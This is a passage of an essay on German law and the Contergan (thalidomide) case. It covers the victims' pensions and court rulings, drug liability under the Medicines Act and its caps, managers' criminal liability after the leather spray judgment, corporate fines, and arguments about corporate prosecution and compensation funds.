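| 2017 | 662 euros | 7,480 euros |
| 2024 | 855 euros | 9,656 euros |

Only the highest pension rose sixfold in 2013, while the lowest rose to about 2.4 times its previous level. The increase cost the federal government an extra 90 million euros a year, which means the average pension nearly quadrupled. In nominal terms, one year of this extra spending exceeded the 150 million DM (about 77 million euros) set aside for the victims in 1971.

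The 2013 amendment also introduced payments for specific needs such as rehabilitation, aids and dental care. Since 2017 the foundation has paid these as a yearly flat rate, so victims no longer have to apply for each item. In 2024 the rate ranged from 5,676 to 14,700 euros, depending on the severity of the injury.

About 2,500 people in Germany and abroad were receiving benefits in 2024. Since 2009, Contergan pensions have risen by the same percentage as ordinary state pensions. State pensions rose by 3.74 per cent in July 2025 and were due to rise by 4.24 per cent in July 2026, according to grenzinfo.eu's *German Pension Expected to Increase by 4.24 Percent as of 1 July* (2026). Applied to the 2024 rates, the two increases give a monthly Contergan pension of about 925 to 10,440 euros in the second half of 2026.

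### The deduction of foreign payments

In 2012, 288 of the foundation's 2,681 pensioners lived abroad, including 63 in Brazil and 28 in Ireland. Some also received thalidomide payments from the country they lived in. Since August 2013, the foundation has deducted such payments from their German pensions.

An Irish victim challenged the rule under which the foundation deducted his Irish payments from his German pension. He was entitled to 3,686 euros a month from Germany, but the foundation deducted the 1,109 euros he received from Ireland, leaving him 2,577 euros. The Federal Administrative Court doubted that the rule was constitutional and referred it to the Constitutional Court, which upheld it on 21 November 2023.

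The judges agreed with the plaintiff that the pension was property. A social benefit counts as property only if the recipient has contributed something significant to it. The victims had done so by losing their claims against Grünenthal, while the state took over the 100 million DM from the settlement. The deduction therefore interfered with his property. But the court found the interference justified, because both countries were paying for the same injuries and the legislature wanted victims with equal injuries to receive equal support. In its 2024 press release on the order, the court described the interference as moderate, since the same amendment had raised pensions considerably.

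The plaintiff's figures support this last point. Even after the deduction, his German pension was more than twice the highest rate of 2012. The Federal Constitutional Court also reasoned that victims abroad had agreed to the foundation solution. This argument is weaker, because the 1971 Act had provided for deducting only what other potentially responsible parties paid. Victims who signed the waiver on those terms had not agreed to a deduction for help from their own governments.

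### Criticism and replies

Harald Stock, then head of Grünenthal, apologised to the victims in 2012. According to Valle Thiele, he apologised for how late the company had approached them and said that it had somehow not found the way to them. He did not apologise for selling the drug, and he maintained that Grünenthal had developed Contergan in line with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence covers only the period before the launch, whereas the Aachen court found that the company warned of nerve damage too late once the drug was on sale. A few days after the apology, Stock announced a new company foundation to expand a hardship programme that Grünenthal had started the year before.

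In questions to the government in 2012, the Left Party called the settlement agreement immoral and argued that the state owed the victims effective and lasting help because it had barred all claims against the company. The government replied that the Constitutional Court had repeatedly upheld the replacement of the claims and had not found the benefits inadequate. This was correct, but the court had applied a lenient test in 2010, and the Heidelberg researchers' findings led parliament to raise the pensions sharply within a year of the government's reply.

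The party also objected that government representatives held the majority in the foundation's governing bodies. They still hold the majority on its council, where in 2024 federal ministries chose three of the five members and the victims could propose the other two.

Some victims also want compensation for lost earnings. The *Forderungskatalog* (list of demands) of the victims' network Contergannetzwerk Deutschland describes people who started work late, had to stop early and now receive ordinary pensions of only 200 to 500 euros a month. The network points out that people injured in war, by vaccines or by violent crime can receive compensation for damage to their careers. The Constitutional Court had rejected a similar comparison in 2010 on the grounds that the state compensates those groups for other reasons, such as a sacrifice for the community or its failure to protect them from crime.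 The comparison with crime victims is closer than the court allowed, because the state had also failed to control the sale of Contergan.

The victims' need for support is still growing. The German government reported in 2024 that the victims, then about 60, were in the general physical condition of people aged 80 to 85. In a survey of 504 victims, about 85 per cent said their health had worsened over the previous five years, and only one in four still had a job.

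Many victims depend on relatives who have given up paid work to look after them. The pension stops when the victim dies. The victims' federation, the Bundesverband Contergangeschädigter (2024), says this leaves a large share of the bereaved in lasting financial hardship. It has asked for a survivor's benefit for those who provided years of care.

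## Who would answer for such harm under German law since then?

If a new drug injured thousands of children in Germany today, its manufacturer would owe them damages even if nobody in the company had made a mistake, but only up to a total of 120 million euros. Prosecutors could charge the managers, who have had a clear duty to recall dangerous products since a 1990 judgment. Prosecutors still could not charge the company itself, but the authorities could fine it.

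### Authorisation and reports of side effects

Parliament passed the second Medicines Act on 24 August 1976, and it took effect on 1 January 1978. Since then, companies have had to submit test results and expert opinions to get a drug authorised for sale, where previously they only had to register it. The federal government's bill for the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975), aimed to ensure that every drug had the necessary quality, efficacy and safety. Modern authorisation rules normally require tests on pregnant animals of two species, usually a rodent and the rabbit. Thalidomide caused malformations in rabbits in 1962, so such tests would probably have exposed the danger before the launch.

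Other provisions of the bill fit the Contergan case closely. One banned companies from giving the false impression that a drug has no harmful effects even after prolonged use, and Grünenthal had advertised Contergan as completely non-poisonous. Section 5 banned the sale of a drug if there was reasoned suspicion that its normal use did more harm than medical science considers acceptable.

Reasoned suspicion is a higher threshold than the "slight degree of suspicion" that the Aachen court considered enough to oblige a manufacturer to act. But breaking section 5 is punishable by up to three years in prison, or up to ten in especially serious cases, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the drug injured any particular person. Kaufmann had called for offences of this kind in his criticism of the Aachen court.

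The Act also ended the manufacturer's near-monopoly on reports of side effects. A federal authority now collects and evaluates these reports, following a graduated plan that can end in the drug being withdrawn from the market. Companies must report suspected serious side effects within 15 days of learning of them. The system still depends on doctors recognising and reporting side effects, which they often fail to do.

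### Strict liability and its limits

The 1975 bill proposed a drug compensation fund with compulsory contributions, its own administration and an arbitration board, instead of strict liability for each company. Parliament rejected the fund, made each company liable for its own drugs, and required companies to cover that liability with insurance or a bank guarantee.

Under section 84, a company must pay if its drug kills someone or causes a significant injury, and either the drug, used as intended, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable or the harm resulted from inadequate labelling or instructions. The victim does not have to prove fault. The company is liable even for a danger that no scientist could have detected when it sold the drug. Under this rule, victims would not have had to show that Grünenthal could have foreseen the malformations, a question the Alsdorf trial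 never reached.

Victims still had to prove that the drug had caused their injury. In the 1990s, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wanted parliament to ease this burden. In April 1994, the legal affairs committee advised against the Bundesrat's proposals on causation and on damages for pain and suffering, according to a report by the member of parliament Anneliese Augustin. Parliament changed both rules in 2002. If a drug is capable of causing the injury in the circumstances of the individual case, courts now presume that it did. They consider the dose, the length of use, the timing and the type of injury, among other things. The presumption does not apply if something else in the victim's case could also have caused the injury, but another drug generally does not count.

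The 2002 reform also gave victims a right to information from the company under section 84a. How much a manufacturer must disclose was still in dispute in February 2026, when the Federal Court of Justice was dealing with a case against a vaccine maker (Fiedler 2026, *Arzneimittelhaftung*).

Section 88 limits what the company owes under strict liability. *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*, an English translation of this part of the Act, lists the current amounts. If the claims exceed the total limit, each victim's payment shrinks in proportion. Section 94 requires companies to have cover up to these limits. The last two rows of the table show what each child would receive if 2,500 victims shared the total equally.

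| | As enacted in 1976 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum for one person | 500,000 DM | 600,000 euros |
| Yearly pension for one person | 30,000 DM | 36,000 euros |
| Total lump sums for one drug | 200 million DM | 120 million euros |
| Total yearly pensions for one drug | 12 million DM | 7.2 million euros |
| Lump sum for each of 2,500 children | 80,000 DM | 48,000 euros |
| Yearly pension for each of 2,500 children | 4,800 DM | 2,880 euros |

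The limit for one person has more than doubled since 1976. The total limit was then 200 million DM, or about 102 million euros, and has risen by only about 17 per cent, while prices have more than doubled.

### A second Contergan case

If a company sold a drug like Contergan today, and a child had the typical injuries and a mother who took the drug in the sensitive weeks of pregnancy, a court would presume that the drug caused the injuries. The child could claim damages despite being injured before birth, because German civil courts have awarded damages for such harm since the 1950s.

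The total limit would then reduce the payments, because it covers the maximum lump sum for only 200 people. Split among 2,500 children, it would give each child 8 per cent of that maximum, or a pension of 240 euros a month. The lowest Contergan pension in 2024 was 855 euros a month.

The children could also sue for negligence, where compensation is not capped. Since 1968 the Federal Court of Justice has made such cases easier to win by generally requiring the manufacturer to show that it was not at fault once a victim proves that a defective product caused the injury. But a company that had followed the testing rules and warned promptly might well be able to show this, and the children would then depend on the capped payments or on parliament.

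A wider reform of product liability does not solve this problem. The new Product Liability Act, which the Bundestag passed in October 2026 according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), applies from 9 December 2026. It also covers software and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Citing the EU directive behind the reform, the Bundesregierung's bill for the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), gives two examples of causation that is complex to prove: the link between a drug and a health problem, and a case that depends on how an AI system works. Where proof is excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that the link is likely.

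Victims of authorised drugs will rarely benefit from this reform, because section 21 of the bill leaves them under the Medicines Act. The bill also abolishes the total limit on a manufacturer's liability for personal injury, but only for other products. A manufacturer of household goods could therefore owe more for a mass injury than a drug company. But the household goods manufacturer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have detected the defect, a defence that drug companies do not have.

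### The managers and the leather spray judgment

The leading authority on managers' criminal liability is the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), in which the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) upheld the convictions of four managing directors. From late 1980, their group of companies received reports that people had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. The victims suffered coughing, fever and fluid in the lungs, and some needed intensive care. The group changed the recipe several times, but the reports continued.

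On 12 May 1981 the directors held a special meeting about the injuries. The head of the central laboratory told them that tests had found no evidence of toxic properties. The directors decided to commission more tests, improve the warnings on the cans, and consider a recall only if the new tests revealed a real product defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. More people fell ill, but the company did not recall the sprays until September 1983, after the federal health authorities had intervened.

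Nobody identified the harmful substance. The judges held that this did not matter as long as the trial court had excluded every other possible cause. The victims' illnesses had followed a very similar course, and the recipes had also damaged the lungs of animals. The court accepted proof that a product was harmful without proof of how it caused the harm, much as the Aachen judges had done with thalidomide.

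The directors had created a danger by selling the sprays, so they had to prevent injuries from cans already in the shops. New warnings could not reach those cans, so only a recall would have been enough. The directors were not entitled to wait for scientists to identify the harmful substance or to rely on the authorities' view that milder measures were sufficient. They also had to put consumers' health before the cost of a recall and the damage to the company's reputation. The judges left open whether a recall is required if the harm is slight and the recall could ruin the company.

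In a crisis that affects the whole company, every managing director is responsible, whatever his department. None of the four could order a recall alone, but each had to do everything he reasonably could to bring about a joint decision. A director could not escape liability by arguing the others would have outvoted him. So Grünenthal's managing directors could not have defended themselves by saying that reports of nerve damage were a matter for the research department.

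The criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe considered part of this reasoning circular. If three directors oppose a recall, the fourth director's vote makes no difference, so it is hard to say that his failure to vote for it caused an injury. The court solved this by treating the directors as joint perpetrators and attributing the whole decision to each. Puppe replied that nobody can be a joint perpetrator without having contributed to the cause. Kirsch (2010), in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, reports both this objection and Beulke and Bachmann's answer that a shared plan and an essential role in it are enough. Their answer works for intentional offences, in which people can share a plan to act wrongly, but it is less convincing for negligence, the easiest charge to bring against Grünenthal's managers.

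Two of the directors received suspended prison sentences of eighteen months and a third received one year, also suspended. The fourth was fined. The court acquitted the head of the laboratory.

In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions of two managers whose company had sold wood preservatives that customers blamed for chronic illnesses. But it held that judges may find causation by weighing all the evidence together, even if scientists disagree. The case was discontinued in 1996 in return for payments. The symptoms were common and had many possible causes, so they were much harder to trace to a product than acute lung damage or a rare malformation.

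In a second Contergan case, prosecutors could charge the managers with selling a dangerous drug, but probably not with injuring the children. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1983 that harm to an embryo does not count as bodily harm, and the leather spray judgment did not change that.

### Penalties for the company

Section 30 of the Administrative Offences Act allows authorities and courts to fine a company if one of its leading people commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. They can do so even if that person is not convicted. Since a reform in 2013, the maximum fine has been 10 million euros for an intentional crime and 5 million for a negligent one, but it can exceed these amounts to remove the profit from the offence. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen accepted a fine of one billion euros over manipulated diesel engines, including 995 million for its economic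 gain.

This method works less well when the damage a product causes far exceeds the revenue from it. Grünenthal's total revenue from Contergan was less than 2 per cent of the damage that the families' representatives estimated.

In June 2020 the federal cabinet approved a bill for a separate law on corporate sanctions. It would have obliged prosecutors to investigate companies, whereas the current law leaves this to their discretion. Large companies would have faced fines of up to 10 per cent of their turnover, with reductions if they investigated themselves and cooperated. Courts could also have announced convictions publicly if there were many victims. Business associations and many conservative politicians opposed the bill, and it lapsed at the 2021 election without a final vote.

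The next government promised to reform corporate sanctions but did not pass a law. To implement an EU directive on environmental crime, the justice ministry proposed in October 2025 to raise the maximum fines in section 30 to 40 million and 20 million euros. The proposal would not have introduced corporate criminal liability.

### Do trials of individuals still fail?

The Love Parade trial ran into difficulties similar to those at Alsdorf, decades later and in a case that had nothing to do with medicines. A crush at this music festival in Duisburg killed 21 people and injured more than 650 on 24 July 2010. Prosecutors charged ten people from the city administration and the organising company. The regional court at first refused to hold a trial because it considered the main expert report unusable, but a higher court overruled it. The trial began in December 2017, more than seven years after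 the deaths.

In February 2019 the court ended the case against seven defendants. The other three refused to pay money to have their case dropped. On 4 May 2020, after 184 hearing days, the court ended their case too, without conditions. The judges thought that many people's mistakes had combined to cause the disaster and that each remaining defendant's guilt was probably minor. The pandemic had interrupted the hearings, and the time limit for a verdict would expire that summer.

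Like the court at Alsdorf, the Love Parade court had to divide a collective failure into individual shares, and each share looked small. No one seriously doubted that the crush had killed the victims, so scientific uncertainty alone cannot explain why such trials fail. The leather spray case ended in convictions, largely because the directors knew of the injuries, met to discuss them and decided together against a recall. At the Love Parade, responsibility was spread over planning, permits, policing and crowd control. Grünenthal's case lies between the two, because its managers had years of warnings about nerve damage but no comparable warnings about the malformations.

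These cases suggest that a conviction is much easier to obtain when prosecutors can point to a specific decision the accused made after a warning, but there are too few of them to show how often mass-harm trials fail.

### Duogynon: alleged victims without a fund

Duogynon was a hormone preparation that the Berlin company Schering sold in West Germany from the 1950s until around 1980. Doctors used it as a pregnancy test, among other things. Parents later blamed it for malformations in their children. Schering denied the link, as does Bayer, which bought Schering in 2006. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn's history of the dispute describes it as a case of "ignorance production", in which the actions of companies and authorities partly caused the lack of firm knowledge.

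The alleged victims cannot rely on strict liability if their mothers received the drug before 1 January 1978, because the transitional rule in lexmea's *§ 118 AMG* excludes damage from drugs dispensed before that date. They would have to prove fault instead, and their claims are now very old. In 2012 a Berlin court dismissed one man's claim for damages because he had sued too late.

The scientific evidence is also much weaker than for Contergan. In 2018, Carl Heneghan and colleagues at Oxford pooled earlier studies and estimated that hormonal pregnancy tests raised the odds of a malformation by about 40 per cent. A British expert group had concluded a year earlier that the evidence did not support a causal link. Even if the Oxford estimate is right, about seven in ten of the exposed children with malformations would have had them anyway, and nobody could tell which ones, whereas thalidomide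 caused a rare and recognisable pattern of malformations.

Parliament could create a fund despite this uncertainty, but it would have to either pay many people whom the drug had not injured or set a standard of proof that few could meet. Unlike the Duogynon families, the Contergan families also had leverage, because the company was under prosecution and willing to pay to end all claims.

### The argument for convicting companies

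Supporters of corporate criminal liability argue that victims and the public need an official finding of who was at fault. Trials of individuals often fail to provide one, because a company can act wrongly through many small failures. A court that could judge the company as a whole would not have to attribute the entire wrong to one manager. But a company that fears a long trial has strong reasons to negotiate, and it can accept a penalty in exchange for a short, carefully worded statement. Victims may then learn less than they would from a contested trial of the company's managers. The need for an official finding therefore supports corporate prosecution only if the court has to publish the facts even when the company cooperates.

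A second premise is that the threat of conviction makes companies more careful. A fine linked to turnover gives owners a reason to supervise their managers, and a conviction can damage a firm's reputation. Opponents reply that owners and employees who did nothing wrong bear the cost, and that civil damages and regulatory fines already give companies similar incentives. The second objection is weaker for drugs than for most products, because the Medicines Act caps strict liability. A criminal fine could restore some of the missing deterrence, but it goes to the state, and a company near bankruptcy might have less left for the victims. Raising the cap would also deter companies, and the victims would receive the money.

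### The argument for compensation funds

Compensation funds are supposed to pay faster than courts because they can skip the question of fault and have experts assess thousands of similar injuries by one set of rules. But a fund cannot pay until someone agrees to finance it, which is why the Contergan victims waited more than ten years for theirs. The standing fund in the 1975 bill would have avoided that delay, since companies would have contributed before the next disaster.

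A fund can also cover people who would lose in court, such as those who have no records or cannot afford a lawyer. But parliament decides who qualifies. The 1971 Foundation Act left out the adults with polyneuritis, and the Duogynon families have no fund. Courts are open to anyone with a claim, though many claims fail. This is a good reason to let victims choose between a fund and a lawsuit, but companies will usually pay less into a fund that does not protect them from being sued.

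Finally, supporters argue that a fund can raise its payments as victims age and need more help, though German courts can also adjust a pension they have awarded if circumstances change substantially. The bigger advantage of a public fund is that the state can keep paying when a company no longer exists or cannot pay. But if the law has released the company from all further claims, taxpayers bear every increase even when the company is still profitable. Parliament could avoid this by making the company's contribution rise with the victims' needs, or by charging the whole industry. Companies would then lose the certainty that made Grünenthal willing to pay.
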